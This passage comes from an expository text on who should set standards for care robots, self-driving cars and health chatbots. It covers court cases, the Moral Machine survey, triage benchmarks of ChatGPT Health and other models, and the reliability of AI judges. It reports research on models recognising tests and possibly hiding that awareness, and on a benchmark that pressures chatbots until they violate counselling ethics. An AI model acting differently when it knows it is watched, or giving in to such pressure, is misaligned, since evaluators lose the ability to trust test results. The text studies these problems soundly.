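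Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan disagreed about whether economists should get more votes. Estlund argued that expertise justifies political power only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, and that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan is right that majorities need a justification too. But this dispute is about laws that bind everybody, whereas a patient who refuses treatment does not claim to know best or to have a majority behind them.

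The England and Wales High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) is a well-known case of such a refusal. The Independent's *Miss B* describes a 43-year-old social care professional paralysed from the neck down by a haemorrhage in her spinal column. A ventilator kept her alive, and she asked the hospital to switch it off. According to CASCAIDr's *B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2017), psychiatrists first found that she had the capacity to decide, and preparations began, but the psychiatrists then changed their view. The judge ruled that she did have capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully, and awarded her £100 in damages.

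Her doctors knew more than she did about ventilators and spinal injuries. They could tell her what would happen if they switched the ventilator off, but not whether her life on it was worth continuing.

When assessing capacity, a doctor who finds a patient's choice terrible may conclude that the patient cannot be thinking clearly, and the doctor's expertise can then turn into authority over the decision without anyone noticing. The judge in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* warned against this. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 4PB, the court's guidance is that a refusal may reflect "a difference in values rather than an absence of competence". However, according to another summary of the case, a decision with especially grave consequences might require a higher degree of capacity.

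A care robot's developers face the same problem when its user refuses an ambulance. The robot could test the user's understanding by asking what might happen if nobody comes. If it instead treated the refusal as a sign of confusion, no refusal could succeed, and the developers would have let medical opinion override the user while appearing only to check the user's capacity to decide. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by Germany's government-appointed Ethics Commission, makes a similar point about care robots. A robot may lay out a patient's medicines, but the patient must keep the right to decide whether to take them.

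The two ideas are easiest to separate in cases of refusal, because most of the consequences fall on the person who refuses. But when a liver goes to one patient, another has to wait, so no single patient is entitled to choose the rule, and somebody has to decide for people who want different things.

### How far clinicians agree

Clinicians disagree with one another about how a chatbot should respond. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated ChatGPT's answers to people in serious distress, OpenAI found that they agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. It called this reliability "fair".

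Whether 74% agreement is good depends on how often the clinicians reject answers. Two people who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If both clinicians reject a share *r* of the answers, *p*ₑ is *r*² + (1 − *r*)². A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For 100 answers and 74% agreement, two rejection rates give very different results:

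| | Each clinician rejects 50 | Each clinician rejects 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept | 37 | 72 |
| Both reject | 37 | 2 |
| They disagree | 26 | 26 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | −0.02 |

In the first case, the second clinician confirms 37 of the first clinician's 50 rejections. In the other, the second clinician confirms only two of 15, so a developer trying to find out which answers were dangerous would learn almost nothing from either clinician.

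OpenAI hasn't published a kappa or the rejection rates, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Its choice of difficult conversations makes a very low rejection rate less likely. On a scale that medical researchers often use, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. If OpenAI used the word that way, 74% agreement would imply that each clinician rejected between 21% and 32% of the answers.

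A low kappa is less of a problem for comparing models than for judging single answers. If clinicians apply the same inconsistent standards to two models, many of their errors will cancel out over hundreds of ratings, and the better model will still tend to score higher. But training often uses a label for each answer, so the errors matter more there.

### What one label leaves out

Developers often turn several ratings into a single "correct" label by majority vote, as Lyu and colleagues did with three physicians per question. If three clinicians rate every answer and any two of them agree 74% of the time, they will be unanimous on 61% of the answers and split two to one on the other 39%. The vote hides this difference, so a model trained on the labels cannot learn that one of the three clinicians objected to some of the answers labelled good. A clinician who rejects a benchmark's reference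 answer is counted as wrong.

The label also leaves out why the clinicians disagreed. In one of OpenAI's sample answers, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and ChatGPT tells them that no aircraft or outside force can do this. One clinician might approve because the answer doesn't support the delusion. Another might worry that contradicting the user so flatly will make them stop listening. A study could settle how often users stop listening. But if it found that one in ten did, the clinicians could still disagree about whether that was acceptable for the sake of a clear answer, and more data wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

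Majority voting can also overrule the same people every time. OpenAI's network includes nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. A psychiatrist whose patients live a day's journey from the nearest clinic may want a chatbot to do more itself, while one in a large city may want it to refer people sooner. If most raters work in cities, the first psychiatrist will lose nearly every vote on this point, and the labels will mark the city view as correct everywhere.

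### Whom a car should spare

The public and a panel of experts have given conflicting answers to the same driving problem. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website where anyone could say what a self-driving car should do when every option kills somebody. Each dilemma had two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or three passengers. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. More than 2.3 million people made 39.61 million decisions in 233 countries and territories.

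Participants' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters had a 49-percentage-point advantage over older ones, so when participants had to choose between the two, they spared the young about three times out of four.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 participants and found three broad groups:

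- The "Western" group contains North America and much of Europe.
- The "Eastern" group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker.
- The "Southern" group consists of Latin American countries and some places with French influence, including France itself. It had the strongest preference for sparing the young, and also strongly favoured women and fit people. Its preference for humans over pets was weaker than elsewhere.

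People in richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Across the whole sample, respondents' age, sex, income, education, politics and religion changed the strength of their preferences but never reversed them.

Germany's Ethics Commission had already taken a different view in June 2017. A former constitutional judge chaired the fourteen-member commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation. Rule 9 of its report forbids cars from choosing between victims by personal features such as age or sex. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, though under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

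The practical argument for listening to the public is that agreement among ethicists achieves nothing if citizens refuse to buy self-driving cars or allow them on the roads. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a car that gives children no priority kills some of them. There is also a moral argument for favouring the young. Everyone who lives long enough is young first and old later, so over a whole life such a rule protects and burdens people alike, but people who are already old when it begins get only the burden.

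The commission's best argument starts from dignity. Sacrificing innocent people for others uses them as mere instruments, which Germany's constitutional court had ruled out in 2006 in a case about shooting down hijacked aircraft. Saving the greater number can still be defensible, because nobody knows who the victims will be when developers write the program. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of three, and each of the four is equally likely to be the one standing alone. If the car always spares the group, each person has a one in four chance of dying, compared with three in four if it always spares the person alone. All four would have reason to accept in advance a rule that spares the group, but adults would have no such reason to accept a rule that spares children over them.

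This defence holds only if the program reduces the risk equally for every road user, which is hard to achieve. Cyclists usually travel alone and cars often carry several people, so a rule based on the number of people could repeatedly favour those in the car. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some.

Neither process settles who should decide. The survey's participants were self-selected, and their answers also favoured executives over homeless people, a preference hardly anyone would want in a car's software. They knew for certain who would die, whereas a real car can only estimate probabilities. The commission published reasons that other people can examine, but none of its listed members represented an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists. Awad and colleagues do not claim that public preferences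 should decide policy, and they hope that governments will organise inclusive consultations.

### What German law adopted

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 adopted only part of the commission's report. It requires a self-driving car to have a system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm and that gives human life the highest priority. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The act therefore follows the commission's view on age rather than that of the survey's participants.

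The Act contains no general ban on offsetting victims and no duty to save the greater number. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* describes this as non-regulation and questions whether the law can serve as an international model. After a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first, a 2022 decree barred cars from treating the lives of people outside as less important than those of their occupants. The European Union included the same requirement, and the ban on weighing personal characteristics, in its 2022 rules for approving automated vehicles.

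Where the Act sets no rule, somebody still has to program the car. If a manufacturer's planning software minimises total risk, it will usually favour the larger group, and the manufacturer will have decided a question on which the commission could not agree.

### Four claims to authority

Developers have the weakest claim to decide such matters, but they decide whatever nobody else has settled. They have expertise in what their system can detect and do, and they also have a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI, for example, could choose which of its clinicians' objections to accept.

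Professional bodies can claim long experience of hard cases, and their members have agreed to follow a code. Chatbot users haven't agreed to it and didn't choose the people who wrote it. A professional body therefore has good grounds for saying what competent treatment involves, but less authority to say how much privacy an older person should give up to be safer at home.

The law binds everyone, including people who disagree with it. In a democracy, voters can replace lawmakers, and courts can hear a person who has lost out, as the High Court heard Ms B. This gives the law the best claim to settle conflicts between people. But laws are slow to change and often aren't specific enough to answer a developer's questions.

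The people affected have to live with the results, and they sometimes notice what experts miss, as a patient group did with the liver score's five-year cap. But their interests differ. A group whose members tend to need transplants in their thirties has good reason to object to a score that favours older patients, and older patients might reasonably object to its replacement.

These claims cover different parts of a standard, so a team can often combine them. For a robot's response to a fall, the law sets the conditions for overriding a refusal, clinicians estimate the danger of waiting, users say what kinds of help they would accept, and engineers say what the robot can hear. Problems arise when one group answers for another, for example when engineers choose a one-minute wait because it fits their design.

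Townsend and colleagues say that dialogue with these groups gives the resulting rules legitimacy, but they do not expect it to end every disagreement. Discussion can expose a deeper conflict than anyone had suspected, and people may have to live with some moral conflicts. Handing the decision to a machine doesn't help, because people then argue about whether the machine is entitled to decide.

This view of consultation is sensible, since a losing side can accept a rule it dislikes if it had a fair hearing. But it makes legitimacy depend on how the team runs the process. If a company consults ten satisfied customers after it has already built the product, the losing side has little reason to accept the outcome. A fairer process would include the people most likely to object, and record their objections and any changes the team makes in response.

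### When people still disagree

A team that has consulted widely and still faces disagreement can accept a range of answers. For a chatbot, it could penalise the answers that all its clinicians reject and leave the disputed ones alone, so that training doesn't push the model towards either side. In the example with three clinicians, the team would give up the labels on 39% of the answers. That is a real loss, but it may be better than teaching the model a false certainty. The approach works less well for a robot that must either call an ambulance or not.

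Local versions suit disagreements that follow borders. The EU's rules already require an automated car to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. Local versions are less attractive for life-and-death decisions, because a pedestrian's protection would differ from one country to the next. Local preferences can also reflect local injustice. Awad and colleagues found that participants from more unequal countries were more inclined to spare people of high status, and a car that copied this preference would systematically favour those people. Regulators are also moving towards common standards. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, partly to prevent "fragmented national approaches".

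Leaving the choice to the user works where the consequences fall mainly on that user. Someone buying a care robot could decide, while well, whether it should ring their daughter before it calls an ambulance. A company unwilling to offer a lawful choice could follow the court's guidance to doctors in Ms B's case, which was that those unable to carry out a competent patient's wishes must find others who will. But the owner of a car should not be able to choose how much danger it creates for cyclists. Leaving the choice to the user also works poorly for someone in a manic episode, who may ask a chatbot for encouragement that they would reject a week later.

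The remaining option is not to deploy the system, or to deploy it only where the disputed cases are unlikely to arise. The German commission suggests limiting cars to controllable traffic environments as one way to avoid dilemmas. It would license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, but adds that introducing them may be a moral duty if they can prevent accidents. Waiting for everyone to agree about a rare dilemma could therefore lead to more deaths than any answer to it would. This comparison is harder to make for a chatbot for people in crisis, because nobody yet has good figures for how its users fare with or without it.

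## Why test results may not show how a system will behave

Without good data from real use, developers and regulators have to rely on tests. A test helps them only if it has **construct validity**, meaning it measures the behaviour it is meant to measure. A driving test in an empty car park may measure parking accurately, but it has poor construct validity as a test of driving in traffic.

Tests of chatbots often use narrow proxies for broad qualities. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on eight qualities that matter in mental health support, including reliability and safety. Part of the reliability score comes from US medical licensing exam questions. Part of the safety score comes from sending models disguised harmful requests and using a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) to count how many they refuse. But a model can answer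 exam questions correctly and still treat people badly, and a model that refused every message would have a perfect refusal rate. A psychologist in Iftikhar and colleagues' study objected to a refusal that a chatbot sent to a lonely client late at night. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* also tests how models respond to a crisis, so it covers more than these two proxies, but anyone using its safety scores to compare models still needs to know how they were measured.

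### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

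The study used 30 cases in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Each of these 60 versions was run in 16 variations, producing 960 responses. The variations combined the patient's race (Black or white), sex, a comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide how urgent each case was, and they agreed closely (kappa of 0.90). They chose a single correct level of urgency for half of the cases and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

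ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent of the cases with a single correct level:

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The four emergency cases covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma patient was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times. One response described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences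 as reassuring.

The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. They conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

The comments from friends mattered only in cases with two acceptable answers. They raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3% to 13%, though 30 of the 32 changed responses were still acceptable. Race and sex had no clear effect, but there were too few errors to rule out a meaningful one.

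### Crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of the US suicide and crisis line. In one test case, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts and a possible method. The banner appeared in all 16 variations that gave only symptoms. It appeared in none of those where the researchers added normal blood test results, although such results don't make somebody with suicidal thoughts safer. Laboratory results may have had a similar effect in the ketoacidosis case. ChatGPT Health made errors in five of the 16 variations that included them and in none of those that didn't.

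The researchers then added five more scenarios, making seven with two versions each. The banner appeared in only four of these 14 cases. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author Girish Nadkarni describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* give the counts:

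| Suicidal thoughts | Responses with an alert | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active, with a method in mind | 16 of 96 | 17% |
| Active, without a method | 23 of 96 | 24% |
| Passive | 2 of 32 | 6% |

In this table, alerts were somewhat more common when the user had no method in mind, but rarest in the group at lowest risk. All 23 alerts in the middle row came from a single scenario, where the thoughts are labeled active in the table but passive in the scenario's title. If that scenario moved to the bottom row, the three shares would be 17%, 0% and 39%, which fits Nadkarni's description much better. The data clearly show that the alerts were unpredictable, but whether they were inverted depends on how that one scenario is classified.

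Unpredictable alerts are serious enough by themselves. A family can't rely on a safeguard that disappears when the user pastes in a blood test.

### How many emergencies the study tested

Before publication, one of the journal's reviewers objected that the main finding rested on four emergency cases, that the prompts didn't resemble a real patient's message, and that requiring a single letter as the answer could change what the model recommended. The reviewer also noted that the 16 variations mostly made little difference, so the 960 runs weren't really 960 separate tests.

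In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues added the textbook emergencies, described their study as a stress test and listed the single letter among its limitations. They hadn't tried other wordings of the prompt. They argued that real patients give less complete information, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better in real use.

The reviewer's point about numbers matters a great deal for the 52% figure. With the textbook emergencies included, ChatGPT Health made 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Without the asthma cases, the original figure would be 5 in 32, or 16%. None of these is the error rate for emergencies in general, which depends on how many users have something like the asthma case and how many have something like a stroke. (The researchers tested the textbook cases more than two weeks later, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.)

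OpenAI told Pulse Today, a news site for British GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

### The same cases in other formats

The prompts in the Mount Sinai study required ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence score. It had to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much this format affects the results.

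Five models first answered an asthma case written for the study, with 25 runs per model in each of two formats. When the models could answer freely, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. The two Claude models chose the emergency department every time.

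An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation "rescues" triage. The researchers withdrew this general claim after a fuller replication, which tested six models on the original 60 cases, in one variation each. An AI model rewrote the cases as patients might put them, and a physician checked that the facts and the urgency were the same. This check led to eight replacements. When a model answered freely, two AI judges converted its answer to a letter.

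| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text did worse this time. The differences across all 60 cases were small, but under-triage in the emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%, even though the medical facts were the same.

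The ketoacidosis case without laboratory results shows how this happened. When the models answered in free text, they typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A patient who followed this advice might be in hospital within the hour. But the AI judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions, and the scale has nothing between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". One judge counted only 3 of 12 free-text answers as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted 6. When the models had to answer the same message by choosing a lettered option, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

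The scoring may not explain the whole difference. The models generated a new answer for each format, so their advice may also have differed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the two effects.

In about 60% of the free-text answers, whether the patient should go to hospital depended on information the model hadn't been given, and 37% of the answers included a question for the patient. A test with only one message ends before the patient can reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it answers written in advance, so that every model that asks for the same information receives it in the same form. Such a test could also show whether a model asks about breathing.

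### What survives of each study

Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so they can't show that it would have sent the asthma patient to hospital if it had been free to answer in its own words. ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest it wouldn't have, because it called the attack "moderate" or "not clearly life-threatening" in several of them, which fits the letter it chose. The finding about crisis alerts also stands, since it doesn't depend on the letters and they didn't examine it in their reply.

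Other models also had trouble with the asthma case. With the original prompt and only the symptoms, the six models recommended the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs. In free text with the patient's wording, they never recommended it. Physicians disagree about whether all the other answers were errors. The physician who checked the judges' work for the reply didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. The three physicians in the original study thought it was, and cited guidelines. If the reply's physician is right, 28 of the 33 errors in the headline figure are doubtful.

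The 52% isn't a reliable estimate of how often AI systems miss emergencies. In the one variation the replication used, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency cases, compared with 8 of 48 responses from the six other models. ChatGPT Health's accuracy on all 60 cases was 80.0%, close to the other models' 81.8%. Tests with other cases give different rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

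A health service choosing a symptom checker would learn more from results for each condition, in more than one format, than from any of these averages. ChatGPT Health got every stroke right and nearly every asthma attack wrong, at least by the original study's standard, but its average does not show this.

### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

Changing the format doesn't always have such a large effect. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 invented psychiatric cases in March and April 2026, using a similar four-level scale. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) when they answered with a letter, and 3.8% when they gave a one-sentence recommendation.

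The researchers had set the correct triage levels in advance, and 50 clinicians also rated the cases. Among cases that at least three quarters of the clinicians considered emergencies, the under-triage rate was 8.1%. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63% of the time on average, so some apparent errors may reflect disagreement about the correct level.

The models missed few emergencies, but they often overstated the urgency of other cases. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the models were right less than 20% of the time, worse than random guessing among four levels. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the models ranked cases by urgency in much the same way and differed mainly in where they set their thresholds. A company could therefore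 reduce missed emergencies by lowering its model's threshold, without making the model any better at recognising them.

When the models missed an emergency, their reasons resembled ChatGPT Health's in the asthma case. They often noticed that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but recommended waiting because there was no suicidal intent, violence or other standard sign of an emergency.

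The models gave high confidence ratings to 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a hospital that had nurses review only low-confidence answers would have caught none of them. ChatGPT Health's confidence ratings weren't much more useful. They averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the small difference seems to come from some cases being easier than others.

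The test gave the models more complete information than a chatbot often gets in practice. Another AI model wrote the users' messages and included every fact needed to judge the urgency, so a typical message was 564 words long. Somebody in crisis may write a single line. The study therefore measures how well models judge a complete account, but not whether they would find out what was missing. Two of its authors work for Microsoft, which makes a health assistant and had no models among the 15 tested.

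### When the user keeps pressing

A counsellor may have to refuse the same improper request several times in one session. *When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces MindEth-Bench, which tests whether chatbots keep to professional ethics when a user persists. In the paper's example, a user wants to be told whether to end a relationship. The chatbot first helps the user think it through, but recommends a break-up after more pressure.

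The researchers extracted 106 "principles" from five Chinese sources: the Mental Health Law, two professional ethics codes, a standard for evaluating counsellors and a set of clinical guidelines. Each principle is a specific professional duty that an assessor can check from the chatbot's behaviour. An AI model then wrote scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with one of these duties, and 1,058 scenarios remained after another model and two experts reviewed them.

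Each test conversation works as follows:

1. A simulated user, played by an AI model, makes the opening request, and the chatbot replies.
2. A search program tries out possible continuations, using ten general kinds of pressure, such as urgency or an appeal to sympathy. An AI judge scores the chatbot's reply to each one.
3. The program chooses a kind of pressure that looks likely to produce a violation, and the simulated user writes the next message accordingly.
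4. The conversation ends when the judge finds a violation, or after 15 replies.

All nine models that the researchers tested had far more violations over the whole conversation than in the first reply. These are six of them:

| Model | Violation in first reply | Violation at any point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 71.6% |
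| SoulChat (for mental health) | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| ChatCounselor (for mental health) | 66.7% | 94.1% |

A test of first replies alone would have found problems in about 79 of GPT-5.5's 1,058 conversations and missed another 249. The two models that developers had adapted for mental health support did worse than GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1, so a specialised chatbot isn't necessarily safer. In the longer conversations that went wrong, the open-weight models (those whose parameters are public) most often went straight from refusing, or partly refusing, to doing what the user wanted, while others gave in gradually.

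The rise from 7.5% to 31% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 gets worse as a conversation goes on. The second figure counts a violation in any reply, so it can only stay the same or increase with more replies. If each reply had an independent 7.5% chance of a violation, 69% of conversations would contain one by the fifteenth reply:

1 − (1 − 0.075)¹⁵ ≈ 0.69

GPT-5.5 did much better. Of its conversations that began well, 25% later went wrong, or about 2% per reply. This doesn't show that it improves as conversations go on either, because the scenarios it handles worst tend to end at the first reply and drop out of the later figures. Wang and colleagues likewise caution that their results don't show that longer conversations make models behave worse.

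The violation rates in this test are also not everyday rates, because the program searches for ways to make the model fail. With Qwen3-32B, violations occurred in 55.7% of conversations with the search, compared with 31% when the simulated user chose among the ten kinds of pressure at random. Even the random version was harder than ordinary use, because every scenario contained an improper request and the user never stopped pressing.

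A search like this helps a team find failures to fix. It also gives some idea of how the system may respond to the most persistent users, who may be among the most distressed. To estimate how many ordinary users receive an unethical reply, the team would need to know how often those users make such requests and how long they persist.

Like Health-SCORE's equal points, the overall rate also doesn't reflect severity, so mishandling a crisis counts the same as helping a user exaggerate in an advertisement. The largest group of scenarios (159) covers professional integrity, publicity and duties to colleagues, and another 150 cover consent, practical arrangements and crises.

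### How far to trust an AI judge

An AI judge decided when most of these conversations had gone wrong, so its errors affect the results. Researchers usually check a judge by having people mark a sample of the same answers:

| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and AI judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, 100 conversations | 92% | 87% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 240 recommendations | 83% | 82% |
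| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 23 mostly difficult answers | Only one physician | Matched both judges on 4 answers, and at least one judge on 14 |

The AI judges in the first two studies agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. Agreement looks much lower in the third study, partly because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two judges disagreed. The judges disagreed on 11.5% of all the free-text answers to patients' messages.

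Fraile Navarro and colleagues then had the physician look again at 15 of the disputed answers and separate what the model had recommended from what it should have recommended. The physician now agreed with at least one judge every time about what the model had recommended. But the physician's own recommendation fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only 6 of the 15. The judges had mostly read the answers correctly, and the remaining disagreement was about medicine, which a better AI judge wouldn't resolve.

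A judge with 87% accuracy can still produce a violation rate that is far from the true one. Wang and colleagues' percentages fit a sample in which the judge caught 58 of 65 violations and wrongly flagged 6 of 35 acceptable conversations, or 17%. If its error rates were the same for GPT-5.5, the reported violation rate of 31% would correspond to a true rate of about 19%. This is only a rough illustration, because the same correction would put ChatCounselor's true rate above 100%, so the judge's error rates must differ between models.

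Long conversations make false alarms more likely because the judge has more replies to misjudge. If it wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable replies, it would flag about 14% of 15-reply conversations that contained no violations. The search adds to the problem because it looks for anything the judge will flag, including acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. Experts could estimate how many of the violations were real by checking a large sample of each model's flagged conversations.

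### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge can only assess what a model does during the test. People often behave differently when they know they are being watched, and language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's evaluators report in Fortune (2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated test, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but saw the result as an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

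The problem has continued with newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so.

Invented figures show how this could distort a safety test. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time in ordinary use but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test conversations, its measured rate is:

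0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of the tests as tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. Measured harmful replies would almost halve, although users would notice no difference.

Correcting for this is hard because nobody can observe awareness directly. Evaluators mostly count how often a model mentions being tested, usually in the reasoning it writes before it answers. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested or might just show it less. Forkast concludes that the model had learned to hide its awareness, because it thought more often than its predecessor about how it would be graded. That is a reason to suspect hidden awareness, but a model can think about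 grading without knowing whether a particular conversation is a test.

It is also unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested affects the results of health-advice tests. A request for a triage letter and a confidence score looks like an exam, so a model could easily recognise it as one. That might make the model more careful, or it might make it treat the patient as fictional and give less weight to the consequences. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared exam-style prompts with realistic messages, but this comparison can't separate the effect of awareness from the other effects of changing the format.

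In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its system card for GPT-6 Astra that finding no failures in its alignment tests didn't establish that the model would be reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh those results alongside the evidence that the model could tell when it was being tested. The same caution applies to a health chatbot that passes every test case, particularly if the cases look like an exam. A failure is usually more informative, because the model gave dangerous advice even though it may have known it was being tested. But evaluators still have to check that the scenario was realistic and that the judge read the answer correctly.

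## Checking a system after release

Once a system is in use, its developers can see how it behaves with real people, which avoids the problem of models that recognise a test. But the worst failures are often rare, and somebody has to find them among millions of ordinary conversations or journeys.

### Finding rare cases

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 in every million users. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these people (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everybody else (its specificity):

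| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit signs | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| No explicit signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99% of users correctly, but only one in eight of the users it flags shows the signs it is meant to find. Catching the 75 people it misses would barely change that proportion, because nearly all the errors are false alarms among the much larger group of users without the signs. With a specificity of 99.9%, false alarms would fall to about 1,000, and most flags would be correct.

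Whether seven false alarms for each true case are too many depends on what each alarm triggers. Showing a crisis line number to a novelist writing a sad scene does little harm, but contacting the novelist's family could do much more.

Errors like these also affect the estimate of how common the signs are. An analyst who counted the flags would report 1.14%, almost eight times the true share. The analyst could subtract the expected false alarms, but would need to know their rate very precisely. Assuming a specificity of 99.1% when it was 99% would give a corrected estimate of 0.26% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its figures, and its announcement doesn't include its detectors' error rates. The 0.15% is therefore a rough figure, and it leaves out anyone who is planning suicide but doesn't write about it.

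The problem gets worse as the condition gets rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same imaginary detector looked for those signs, it would be right about only one in 16 of the users it flagged.

### How many successes are enough

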